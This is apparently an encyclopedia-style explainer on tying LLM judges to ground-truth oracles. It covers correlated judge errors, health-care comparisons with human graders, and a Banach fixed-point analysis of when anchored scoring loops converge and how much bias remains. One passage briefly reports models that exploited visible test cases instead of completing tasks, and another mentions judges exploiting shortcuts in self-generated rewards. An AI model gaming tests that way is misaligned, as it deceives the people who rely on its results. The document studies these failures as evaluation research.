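# Anchoring AI Evaluators to a Trusted Oracle: Mixing Judge Scores with Ground Truth, and When the Result Converges

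## Judges, oracles and evaluation that feeds on its own verdicts

Anchoring an AI evaluator means tying the verdicts of a language model that grades other models to an outside signal that the people running the evaluation accept as ground truth, such as a human label or an executed test. People used to do most of the grading, with help from simple formulas that count overlapping words. Now a language model often does it, and developers use its grades to filter data, revise other grades, retrain the grader and train the systems being tested. This process can converge on wrong verdicts, which is why anchoring is needed. Working out how much ground truth would prevent this is partly a mathematical problem and partly a matter of deciding which sources deserve trust.

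### Judges: scores, comparisons and cost

A judge is a language model that scores, labels or compares outputs, most often those of other language models. Its prompt contains the task, the answer or answers to judge and usually a rubric (a written list of criteria). In the scoring format, the judge grades a single answer, for example from 0 to 5. In the pairwise format, it picks the better of two answers to the same question. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, used both formats to evaluate health chatbots in India, and their human raters found comparing answers quicker and easier than grading them. Comparisons also reveal small differences that grades miss when nearly every answer scores high. However, some judges change their verdict when the two answers are swapped, so careful evaluators run every pair in both orders.

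Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and these counts track human opinion poorly on complex or creative tasks. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, attribute the rise of model judges to this weakness and to the cost of human evaluation. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, paid clinicians in Rwanda $9.17 for each response they graded, while the most expensive of the five model judges cost about $0.12. Cheap verdicts make large studies possible. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in five weeks. The same number of human verdicts would cost nearly $5 million at the Rwandan rate.

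### What an oracle can settle

An oracle is the signal that an evaluation treats as ground truth. Most oracles are less authoritative than the name implies, and the common kinds differ in how much they can establish.

A checked proof leaves the least in doubt. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument, accepts or rejects a proof. Once it accepts one, the main open question is whether the formal statement captures what somebody meant to ask. Executed tests leave more in doubt, because they establish that a program returns the right output only for the inputs tried. A system can also pass them without doing the work. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites cases from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, in which models exploited visible test cases instead of completing the task. An exact answer, such as the number at the end of a maths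 problem, can be compared mechanically with an answer key, but the comparison doesn't check the reasoning and repeats any mistake in the key.

Expert labels can cover questions that no program can check, but they also reflect the experts' opinions. Williams and colleagues note that clinicians trained in different settings approach the same case differently, and their own panel needed discussion to reach a consensus. Crowd labels rank last because they record only what most people think. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses language puzzles, each labelled by 100 annotators, and treats the majority label as the truth. The annotators are unanimous on some items but so divided on others that the "correct label" is only the choice of a thin majority.

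This order applies only to the few questions that all five kinds could answer. Trusting an oracle means assuming it is reliable for a particular purpose. A Malayalam speaker without medical training is a good oracle for whether a chatbot's advice reads clearly but a poor one for whether the dose is right. The raters in India were confident about clarity and reported trouble with accuracy. Some tasks have no single right answer. Hamna and colleagues wrote no reference answers, partly to spare experts' time and partly because the answer to a question such as how to cook for a household of three generations depends on who is asking. Williams and colleagues argue that medicine lacks a true definition of "correct", so a model that disagrees with a panel of clinicians might be closer to the right answer than the panel.

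The choice of oracle also changes how good a judge looks. Norman and colleagues scored their 21 judges by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement with the labels and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Against MT-Bench, whose labels record which of two chatbot answers experts preferred, κ ran from 0.376 to 0.511. Against JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, the same judges spread from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Evidence that a judge matches preferences is therefore weak evidence that it can tell right from wrong.

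### Three closed loops

A wrong grade does limited damage if it only appears on a leaderboard. A closed loop begins when a judge's verdicts influence later judges, later scores or the systems it grades. This happens in three main ways.

One model can grade another model's judgments, and Silva and colleagues call the grading model a meta-judge. It receives the question, the answer, and the lower judge's score and reasons, then returns a verdict on that score. In one pipeline they describe, several models rate each judgment and the pipeline discards those rated below a threshold. None of this requires a check against anything outside the models. Ulurmak and Kurban warn of meta-evaluation drift, in which the hierarchy of judges becomes internally consistent while moving away from human or task-based judgment, and a shared preference, such as one for fluency over accuracy, can grow instead of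 shrinking. They present this as a risk, based on surveys of judge unreliability, rather than as a measured effect.

A judge can also learn from its own verdicts. In Meta-Rewarding, a method that Silva and colleagues review, one model writes answers, grades them and then compares pairs of its own grades, and the preferred grades become training data for its next version. The method raised a model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 22.9% to 39.4%. The gain is large, but another language model picks the winners on that benchmark. *RecurSE* (2026) describes a judge that trains on checks of its own reasoning, with no human-made labels in the reward. The model has to supervise its own updates without exploiting shortcuts in a reward it generates itself, a difficulty the paper calls circularity. Part of the remedy is a monitor for finding when training should stop.

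Finally, developers can train a system on a judge's scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that systems trained with small judges, of 1.7 billion parameters, all ended with very high scores from those judges. The experimenters then had a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, grade the same systems. Its scores collapsed as the training scores climbed when the training judge gave verdicts without reasoning first, and declined more mildly when the training judge did reason. The "gold standard" in this experiment is itself a language model, so the experiment assumes that its grades are the ground truth.

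Training on a judge can also work. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), both people and model judges preferred the trained system to the untrained one. People who compared answers blind preferred the trained system in 50.7% of cases and the untrained one in 8.7%. The majority of four model judges favoured the trained system in 63.3% of cases. The test was small, and the human raters were not experts.

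This last loop does not need a training run. A judge can send its report back to the system, which revises its answer, and this can repeat for several rounds. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), when judges lacked the material that the system had to respect, the system ended up performing worse than it started on two of three sets of tasks. On instruction following, the loss grew with every round because each wrong report that the system acted on introduced new defects.

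Checking the judge beforehand gives less protection than one might expect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) points out that evaluation benchmarks often give the judge a reference, which it does not have inside the loop. Without one, the judge applies its own criterion, which in that study was the markup convention it had learned rather than that of the target data. The outputs being judged also change during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a fixed set of human-written stories from agreement on stories by a system still in training, and a good result on the first does not guarantee a good result on the second.

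### Why agreement among judges is not validation

When no oracle is available, checking a judge against itself or against other judges can miss its biases. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts from run to run, with a reliability above 0.95, but still favoured one position in the pair. When pairs are shown in both orders, a judge without this bias picks the first answer half of the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from half.

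Agreement between different judges counts as evidence only so far as their errors are independent. Take k judges and let ρ be the average correlation between their errors, measured against trusted labels. The panel then carries about as much independent information as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

separate judges. With ρ = 0 the panel is worth its full number, and with ρ = 1 it is worth one judge. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so extra judges soon add almost nothing. Kohli put nine judges from seven model families through 1,000 items and measured ρ = 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous it was right 90.9% of the time, against the 99.99% that independence predicts.

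The oracle may explain some of this. A third of Kohli's items come from those that the 100 annotators disagreed on most, and when nine models reject the view of a thin majority, they are not clearly wrong. But the effective number was no higher on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, where it was 2.0.

Stronger judges still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, frontier models from three different companies. On RewardBench each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which gave the three judges an effective number of about 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety preferences their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. The effective number describes variance and does not predict how accurate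 a vote will be. On RewardBench the three frontier judges' vote was more accurate than that of a mixed panel of eleven, 93.3% to 91.5%, although the mixed panel had more than twice their effective number.

Switching to a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and finds that the two kinds agree with each other more than with the human labels. The experiments don't establish why, but overly literal reading, shared training data and disagreement among the human raters could each contribute.

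Votes alone cannot reveal an error that every judge shares, because unanimous votes look the same whether the judges are all right or all wrong. Even computing ρ requires trusted labels. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share.

### Two comparisons with human graders in health care

The gap between agreement and validity is clear in health advice, where errors matter and exact answers are rare. Between June and August 2025, Hamna and colleagues interviewed five Indian health organisations, then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Three chatbots (Sarvam-M, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B) answered the questions. Twenty-three native speakers, none of them clinicians, graded the answers "yes", "somewhat" or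 "no" on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and also chose between answers in pairs. Two model judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, did the same grading and pairwise comparisons.

Across individual items, the two judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other and about 0.13 with the human scores. Squaring these correlations shows that the judges shared about 16% of the variation in their scores with each other and under 2% with the human raters. Both judges graded nearly everything close to the top of the scale, which tends to lower correlations, as does noise among human raters, so the 0.13 figure doesn't measure judge error alone. But the judges' scores still correlated about three times as strongly with each other as with the human scores, even though the bunching affected both judges.

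The judges matched the human raters least on helpfulness, at 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M. This is a problem because ordinary users are the natural oracle for what is helpful to them. The judges agreed with people more on the ranking of the chatbots than on individual scores. Both judges and the human raters put Llama last. In the pairwise comparisons, however, the human raters put Qwen3 first, while GPT-4o put Sarvam-M first. An evaluator could therefore have relied on either judge to drop the worst chatbot, but not on GPT-4o to pick the best.

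Williams and colleagues used a more expert oracle: six Rwandan clinicians, who graded about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers, from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two clinicians graded each answer separately, then discussed it until their scores were within one point of each other. The team called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if, with 95% probability, its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus did best, meeting this standard on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 graded more harshly than the clinicians and met it on two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more lenient and met it on one.

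Here too, the judges agreed most with one another. Rank correlation (Kendall's τ-b) averaged 0.51 between judges, 0.37 between clinicians and 0.24 between a judge and a clinician. On one criterion, the potential for demographic bias, nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians found fault with some of the answers. Anyone who checked only whether the models agreed would have concluded that they were most reliable on this criterion.

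Pooling the five judges helped only when human scores guided the pooling. A plain average of the judges' scores reached equivalence on one criterion, while an average with weights fitted to the clinicians' scores reached it on five criteria. Five may be an overestimate, because the team seems to have used the same clinician scores to fit the weights and to test the result.

The result was more favourable in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that Williams and colleagues discuss, where GPT-4.1 matched clinicians on all 34 criteria. Clinicians had already put much of the medical judgement into the rubric by writing specific requirements for each case, and the judge only had to mark each one as met or unmet. The Rwandan clinicians also had a bias, favouring answers written by humans more strongly than any model judge favoured answers from its own model family.

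### Two meanings of "anchor"

The word "anchor" has two nearly opposite uses in work on judges. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found a similar effect in seven of eight models when the prompt contained an arbitrary earlier score. As a remedy for closed loops, anchoring means tying the judge to ground truth. In *Who Drifted* (2026), for example, the current judge keeps re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled items so that any change in the judge becomes visible. The simplest way to tie the judge to ground truth is to average its scores with the oracle's in every round, giving the oracle a fixed weight.

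## The anchored operator and the condition for convergence

Suppose a loop keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each of n items, and write the current scores as a list, v. In every round the judge turns this list into a new one, J(v). J, the judge operator, stands for the whole procedure that leads from old scores to new ones: the prompt, the model and any averaging over repeated calls. The oracle's scores for the same items form another list, o. The anchored operator A blends the two:

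A(v) = (1 − λ)J(v) + λo.

The anchor weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the judge's scores count, and at λ = 1 only the oracle's do. At λ = 0.1, an item that the judge scores 0.9 and the oracle scores 0.6 gets a blended score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87. The judge starts the next round from 0.87, and blending lowers its next score again. After many rounds the scores may converge to a fixed point, a list of scores that A leaves unchanged. Whether they converge, and whether the starting scores affect the result, depends mainly on λ and on one property of the judge.

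### How strongly a judge reacts to earlier scores

A judge with no access to earlier scores returns the same list whatever v was, so a loop built on it settles after one round. But many loops expose the judge to earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues list three ways a score can reach it: as metadata on a revised text, as a label from an upstream stage, or as the result of a previous round of self-evaluation.

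The Lipschitz constant L measures how strongly the judge reacts. It is the smallest number for which

‖J(v) − J(w)‖ ≤ L‖v − w‖

holds for every pair of lists v and w, where ‖v − w‖ is the largest difference between the two lists on any single item. A judge that ignores earlier scores has L = 0. With L = 0.8, two lists that differ by 0.10 lead to new lists that differ by at most 0.08. With L = 1.25 the difference can grow to 0.125, and it can grow again in the next round.

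Nobody seems to have measured L for a working judge, but Kapetanovic and colleagues come close. They had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a block of metadata that presented the text as a revision and gave a random earlier score below 4. With the block in the prompt, GPT-4.1's average grade fell by 0.41 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. These drops don't measure L, because they reflect the presence of the whole block, which also contained an attempt number. A closer look at a few models and tasks is more informative because it compares different earlier scores with the block present. Within the tested range, changing the score made comparatively little difference, most clearly for GPT-4.1.

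A judge with that pattern has a small L over the tested range and a roughly constant downward shift. A loop built on it should settle quickly, on grades lower than the judge would give without the metadata. The experiment used only earlier scores that would have failed the text, so the effect of an earlier score above 4 is unknown.

Prompting had mixed results. In a test on numerical grades, with one model and one task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the metadata reduced the total effect. In a separate test, judges assigned categories to industry data with human labels, and their accuracy held up better with the warning. Removing earlier scores from the prompt is a more reliable way to lower L than asking the judge to ignore them.

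### Proof that the blend has one limit

Take any two lists v and w and apply A to both. The oracle's share, λo, is the same in both results, so it cancels:

A(v) − A(w) = (1 − λ)(J(v) − J(w)).

The definition of L then gives

‖A(v) − A(w)‖ ≤ (1 − λ)L‖v − w‖.

The anchored operator therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most q = (1 − λ)L. This bound does not depend on the oracle's scores, so a wrong oracle stabilises the loop as well as a right one.

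When q is below 1, A is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two lists multiplies the distance between them by at most q. Applying A repeatedly therefore leads to the same fixed point from any starting list, by Banach's fixed-point theorem (1922).

1. Start from any list v₀ and let vₜ₊₁ = A(vₜ). Each change is at most q times the size of the one before, so the change after round t is at most qᵗ‖v₁ − v₀‖.
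2. These changes shrink at least as fast as a geometric series. All the changes still to come after round t therefore add up to at most qᵗ‖v₁ − v₀‖ / (1 − q), which goes to zero as t grows. The lists crowd together, and because the set of possible lists has no gaps, they approach some list v*.
3. A contraction is continuous, so when vₜ approaches v*, A(vₜ) approaches A(v*). But A(vₜ) is just the next list in the sequence, which also approaches v*. Hence A(v*) = v*, and v* is a fixed point.
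4. Suppose w* were another fixed point. Applying A leaves both lists where they are, yet it has to shrink the distance between them by the factor q. Only a distance of zero allows that, so w* = v*.
5. Applying the contraction bound to vₜ and v* round after round gives ‖vₜ − v*‖ ≤ qᵗ‖v₀ − v*‖. This is geometric convergence: the remaining distance falls by at least a fixed proportion each time.

The same reasoning gives a stopping rule. If the last round changed no score by more than c, the scores are within cq / (1 − q) of the limit. With q = 0.9 and c = 0.01, they could still be 0.09 away, so an evaluator who stops as soon as the scores barely move may stop too early.

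### How large the anchor weight has to be

For L above 1, the condition (1 − λ)L < 1 rearranges to

λ > 1 − 1/L.

A judge with L below 1 converges without an anchor. One with L exactly 1 needs an anchor, but any positive λ is enough. The anchor weight must exceed 0.2 at L = 1.25, 0.5 at L = 2, and 0.9 at L = 10. For a judge that strongly amplifies differences, convergence is guaranteed only when the oracle supplies most of the score, and by then there is little reason to run the judge on those items.

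Convergence is slow when λ is just above the threshold. With L = 1.25 and λ = 0.25, q is 0.9375, and the bound allows up to 72 rounds before the distance to the limit has fallen by a factor of 100. Raising λ to 0.6 lowers q to 0.5 and the bound to seven rounds. An evaluator who wants a particular rate q can set λ = 1 − q/L.

### Worked examples with one item

Consider a single item whose true score is 0.6, and an oracle that returns exactly 0.6.

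A damped judge follows the rule J(v) = 0.8v + 0.18. Its L is 0.8, so it converges with no anchor, and solving v = 0.8v + 0.18 gives the limit 0.90. If the loop starts at the true score of 0.60, the next scores are 0.66, 0.71 and 0.75, and the score reaches 0.87 after ten rounds. At the truth, one round of judging adds an error of only 0.06, which might pass for a small bias in a one-off comparison with human graders. But each round carries over 80% of the existing error and adds another 0.06, so the total approaches 0.06 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.30. This is a numerical example of the meta-evaluation drift that Ulurmak and Kurban warn of.

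An amplifying judge with L = 1.25 follows J(v) = 1.25v − 0.1, clipped to stay between 0 and 1. It leaves a score of 0.40 unchanged but exaggerates any departure from it. Starting from the true score of 0.60, the unaided loop runs 0.65, 0.71, 0.79, 0.89 and then 1, where it stays. Starting from 0.35, it falls to 0. Two evaluators with the same judge and item could therefore reach opposite verdicts because their first guesses differed.

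A small anchor doesn't fix this. At λ = 0.1, the blend equals 1.125v − 0.03 wherever the clipping is inactive, which leaves a score of 0.24 unchanged. Scores that start above 0.24 end at 0.96. Those that start below it, such as 0.20, end at 0.06, even though the oracle supplies the right answer in every round.

| λ | (1 − λ)L | Where the amplifying judge's scores settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 from starts below 0.40, 1 from starts above it |
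| 0.10 | 1.125 | 0.06 from starts below 0.24, 0.96 from starts above it |
| 0.15 | 1.0625 | 0.94 from any start |
| 0.25 | 0.9375 | 0.90 from any start |

The theorem guarantees a single limit when λ is above 0.2. At λ = 0.25, the loop starts from the true score and reaches that limit in 11 rounds, which is faster than the bound implies because the clipped part of the judge's rule is flat. But the limit is 0.90, so considerable bias remains, and reducing it requires a larger anchor weight than convergence does.

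Loops can also fail to settle. Suppose an overcorrecting judge follows J(v) = 1.35 − 1.25v, again clipped, so that it marks down high scores and marks up low ones. The truth, 0.6, is a fixed point of this rule, but a loop that starts at 0.70 goes to 0.48, then 0.76, then 0.40, and ends up alternating between 0.1 and 1 forever. L is 1.25 here too, because it measures the size of a reaction regardless of direction. With any λ above 0.2, the swings shrink and the scores settle on 0.6. The overcorrecting judge therefore needs the anchor to reach the right score, even though that score is a fixed point, while the damped judge converges without the anchor but to the wrong score.

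### Why the condition can be too strict

The row for λ = 0.15 in the table shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In that row, (1 − λ)L is above 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, yet every starting point converges to 0.94. For this judge and this oracle, the lower limit disappears once λ passes 2/15, or about 0.13. L measures the worst stretching anywhere on the scale, and a loop may spend little time where the stretching is worst.

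For a linear judge an exact test exists. Such a judge follows J(v) = Mv + b, where M is a table of numbers (a matrix) that describes how each old score affects each new one, and b is a fixed list. The anchored loop converges from every start if and only if

(1 − λ)r(M) < 1,

where r(M) is the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The spectral radius is the factor by which M stretches or shrinks distances in the long run, as opposed to the most it can do in one round.

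The difference matters when the score of one item influences the score of another, as when a judge grades a batch of essays side by side. Suppose the scores of two essays are e₁ and e₂ away from the fixed point, and one round of judging turns these gaps into 0.5e₁ + 2e₂ and 0.5e₂. A single round can multiply the largest gap by up to 2.5, so L = 2.5 and the general condition requires λ above 0.6. But both eigenvalues of M are 0.5, so the loop converges with no anchor. It can still look unstable in the first round. If essay 1 starts at the fixed point and essay 2 starts 0.1 away, the gap for essay 1 rises to 0.2 in the first round, stays there in the second, and then falls to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06 over the next three.

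The value of L also depends on how distance is measured, and a contraction under any reasonable measure is enough for convergence. If a gap on essay 1 counts one-eighth as much as an equal gap on essay 2, the same judge has L = 0.75. A linear loop with spectral radius below 1 is always a contraction under some measure of this kind, although finding that measure may take as much work as computing the eigenvalues.

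Real judges are rarely linear over the whole scale. Near a fixed point, the spectral radius of the best linear approximation still shows whether small disturbances die out, but it can't rule out other fixed points further away. For example, at λ = 0.1 the amplifying judge has stable fixed points near 0.06 and 0.96.

### What the theorem assumes about scores, oracle and judge

Banach's theorem requires a complete space, meaning one where any sequence of lists that get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Lists of real numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included, form such a space. Rounding can still cancel the anchor's effect. Suppose the judge and oracle use whole grades from 0 to 5, and the evaluator rounds the blended score to a whole grade before the next round. With λ = 0.1, a judge's 4 and an oracle's 2 blend to 3.8, which rounds back to 4. Even a disagreement of four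 grades moves the score by only 0.4, and rounding removes that change. The loop should carry unrounded scores forward and round only for reporting.

Verdicts with a sharp cut-off are harder to handle. If a judge returns 1 when the earlier score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, earlier scores of 0.499 and 0.500 lead to opposite verdicts, so no finite L exists and no λ below 1 satisfies the condition. With the oracle at 0.6 and λ = 0.5, the loop settles at 0.3 or 0.8, depending on the starting score. The lower limit remains until the oracle's weight reaches five-sixths. A loop may also have several limits when judges assign categories, because wrong labels can persist. On the industry data, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that metadata carrying a wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and flipped about 10% of correct judgments to the wrong label.

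The proof also takes o and J to be the same in every round, whereas human labellers change their minds and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Small variations do limited harm. Suppose that in any round the judge's scores differ from J(v) by at most d, and the oracle's from o by at most e. Then the loop ends up within

((1 − λ)d + λe) / (1 − q)

of the fixed point v*, though it may keep wandering inside that range. The factor 1 − q in the denominator is a reason not to set λ just above the threshold. For L = 1.25, a steady oracle and a judge that varies by up to 0.02, the range is 0.24 at λ = 0.25 but only 0.016 at λ = 0.6.

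This bound doesn't help when the judge itself keeps learning, because d then has no fixed upper limit. In *RecurSE*, for example, a copy of the judge audits the judge's reasoning and is refreshed at every training step, so the rule that produces the next verdicts changes along with the verdicts.

The formula for A also assumes that the oracle provides a score for every item in every round. Ground truth is usually too expensive for that, and anchoring only some items or rounds changes the convergence condition.

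### Convergence with no oracle: SILENCER

A loop can have a convergence argument and still lack any connection to the truth. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) studies language models that write benchmarks, supplying both the questions and the answer key. Models tend to do better on tests they wrote. The paper calls this self-bias and measures it by comparing a model's relative performance on its own benchmark with its relative performance on a human-made one. The main cause is wrong answer keys, because a model that repeats its mistake when taking the test gets credit for it.

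To reduce the bias, the method pools benchmarks from several models and gives more weight to the ones that agree with the pool. It starts with equal weights. It then computes every model's weighted average score across the benchmarks and correlates each benchmark's scores with these averages. Each benchmark's new weight is its correlation, with negative values set to zero, plus one millionth. The method rescales the weights to add up to 1 and repeats the calculation with the new weights until they stop changing. It uses the pooled benchmark in place of a human one and needs no human labels.

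Yuan and colleagues claim that this process is a contraction and so, by Banach's theorem, has a single limit. They rewrite the update as a blend of two lists of weights, one equal for all benchmarks and one based on agreement. This has the form of the anchored operator, with equal weights in place of the oracle. But when the benchmarks broadly agree, the added constant gives the equal weights a share of only about one millionth. An anchor that small guarantees a contraction only if the agreement rule barely stretches distances by itself, with an L of at most about 1.000001. In what they label a proof sketch, they note that the correlations have some finite Lipschitz constant but never show that it is small enough.

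The claim of a single limit fails in a simple case. Suppose three models write three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks give the models scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the third gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, which has a correlation of −0.98 with the first pattern. The weights then have two stable outcomes, depending on where they start. If the matching pair starts with most of the weight, the third benchmark correlates negatively with the average and drops to almost nothing, and the pair ends with half the weight each. If the third benchmark starts with most of the weight, it ends with nearly all of it.

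Since the method always begins with equal weights, it would in practice settle on the matching pair. That is the right outcome if the odd benchmark is the faulty one. If the pair shares a faulty answer key, the loop discards the only sound benchmark after one round and still converges. The calculation cannot distinguish these two cases.

A separate proof in the paper, which does hold, helps explain why. It compares a model's expected score when it supplies its own answer key with its expected score when a randomly chosen member of the group supplies the key. On average across the models, the first score is higher by an amount that depends only on how much the models' answers differ. When all the models answer alike, the gap is zero, even if every answer is wrong.

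The method nevertheless works well on the tasks tested. Across three tasks and two ways of generating benchmarks, the average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. Most of this improvement came from parts of the method other than the weighting loop. On mathematics, with the stronger of the two generators, cleaning up the questions and answer keys raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.84, pooling with equal weights raised it to 0.92, and the weighting loop raised it to 0.94. The loop also depends on having many benchmarks to compare. With three generators, it improved on equal weights by only 0.003, and its weights poorly reflected which benchmarks were biased. With seven, the improvement was 0.018 and the weights followed the bias closely. The loop does not use an oracle, but Yuan and colleagues needed one to check whether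 it worked, and they had one only because human-made benchmarks already existed for these tasks.

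## How far the limit lies from the truth

With an anchor weight of 0.25, the amplifying judge's scores settled on 0.90 whatever the starting score, although the oracle supplied the true score of 0.6 in every round. The distance between the fixed point and the truth, called the residual bias, depends on the anchor weight, how strongly the judge reacts to earlier scores, and the error it makes when those scores are correct.

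### A bound on residual bias

Assume for now that the oracle's scores o are true. Let d stand for ‖J(o) − o‖, the largest error the judge introduces in one round that starts from correct scores. At the fixed point, v* = (1 − λ)J(v*) + λo. Subtracting o from both sides, then adding and subtracting J(o), gives

v* − o = (1 − λ)[(J(v*) − J(o)) + (J(o) − o)].

By the definition of L, J(v*) − J(o) has size at most L‖v* − o‖, and J(o) − o has size d. Hence

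‖v* − o‖ ≤ (1 − λ)(L‖v* − o‖ + d),

and collecting the terms in ‖v* − o‖ gives, whenever (1 − λ)L is below 1,

‖v* − o‖ ≤ (1 − λ)d / (1 − (1 − λ)L).

The numerator is the error that one anchored round adds to a correct list. The denominator accounts for the error each round passes on to the next. *Deep Neural Networks as Iterated Function Systems and a Generalization Bound* (2026) gives the general result that if a contraction with constant c moves a point by at most ε, its fixed point lies within ε / (1 − c) of that point. Fractal image compression relies on the same result.

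The bias is zero only if o is the fixed point. That requires o = (1 − λ)J(o) + λo, or (1 − λ)(J(o) − o) = 0, so either λ = 1 or d = 0. If the judge would alter a perfect list, the limit therefore differs from the truth at every anchor weight below 1, and running more rounds doesn't remove the bias.

The damped judge turns the true score of 0.60 into 0.66, so d = 0.06. Its scores settle at 0.90 with no anchor, 0.793 at λ = 0.1, 0.669 at λ = 0.4 and 0.60 at λ = 1. The bound is exact here because the judge is linear and every round moves the score in the same direction. A small anchor has more effect than its weight λ suggests because it is applied again in every round. For this judge, the limit is a weighted average of 0.90 and the oracle's score. The oracle's share is λ / (1 − (1 − λ)L), which is 36% at λ = 0.1 and 77% at λ = 0.4.

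The amplifying judge turns 0.60 into 0.65, so its d is only 0.05, and a one-round test would rank it ahead of the damped judge. At λ = 0.3 the anchored loop is stable because (1 − λ)L = 0.875 is less than 1, but it settles at 0.88. Its residual bias of 0.28 is almost three times the damped judge's at the same weight.

An evaluator who can tolerate a bias of β can solve the bound for the anchor weight:

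λ ≥ 1 − β / (d + βL).

For β = 0.05, the damped judge needs λ = 0.50 and the amplifying judge needs 0.56. For β = 0.01, they need 0.85 and 0.84. At strict tolerances, the term βL hardly matters and the required λ approaches 1 − β/d, so making a judge more accurate reduces the oracle weight more than making it steadier. Judges can be far less accurate than these two. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge of code quality with a mean absolute error of 0.96 against expert reviewers on a scale from 1 to 5, or 0.24 of the scale's range. Even if that judge ignored earlier scores, blending would require an anchor weight of about 0.79 to reduce its average error to 0.05 of the range.

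The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If the overcorrecting judge's rule is shifted so that it too turns 0.60 into 0.65, the bound at λ = 0.3 is again 0.28, but the loop settles at 0.619 because each round undoes part of the previous round's error. The bound also uses the largest error on any single item, so one badly judged item raises the bound for the whole list.

To estimate d, the evaluator has to show the judge correct earlier scores and measure how far the judge moves them. An ordinary validation run doesn't measure d, because the judge sees no earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that grades dropped once a prompt contained revision metadata, so a judge could pass an ordinary validation run and still have a large d inside the loop.

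### Noisy labels and the choice of weight

So far the best anchor weight has been 1, which would make the judge unnecessary. Noise in the oracle changes this. Suppose a new annotator labels the item in every round, and these labels scatter around the true score with a standard deviation σ of 0.2. For a linear judge such as the damped one, and ignoring the ends of the scale, the mean squared error of the settled loop is

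[(1 − λ)d / (1 − (1 − λ)L)]² + λ²σ² / (1 − (1 − λ)²L²).

As λ rises, the squared bias falls and the variance grows. The total error is about as large at λ = 0.1, where nearly all of it is bias, as at λ = 1, where all of it is variance. The error is smallest near λ = 0.39.

| λ | Limit with an exact oracle | Mean squared error, new label each round | Mean squared error, one label reused |
|---|---|---|---|
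| 0 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 0.793 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| 0.4 | 0.669 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The same trade-off appears outside loops. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that an estimate from a small human-labelled set alone has high variance, while one from a judge's verdicts alone is biased. *DIAL* (2026) fits a ranking to human and judge data together. The bias vanishes as the weight on the judge's data goes to zero and approaches a fixed value as that weight grows.

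New labels usually aren't available in every round, but when they are, the loop should anchor to their running average. The average of ten such labels, with no judge, has a mean squared error of 0.004, less than a third of the best figure in the table. Blending in only the latest label discards most of the information in those labels.

Most loops store one label per item and reuse it every round, as in the table's last column. If the label is off by ε, each round adds λε in the same direction and keeps a fraction (1 − λ)L of the accumulated error, so the total tends to λε / (1 − (1 − λ)L). If the loop gets a new label each round, the errors differ in sign and partly cancel. At λ = 0.4, the variance due to the oracle is 0.024 with a reused label and 0.008 with new ones, and running the loop longer doesn't reduce either figure.

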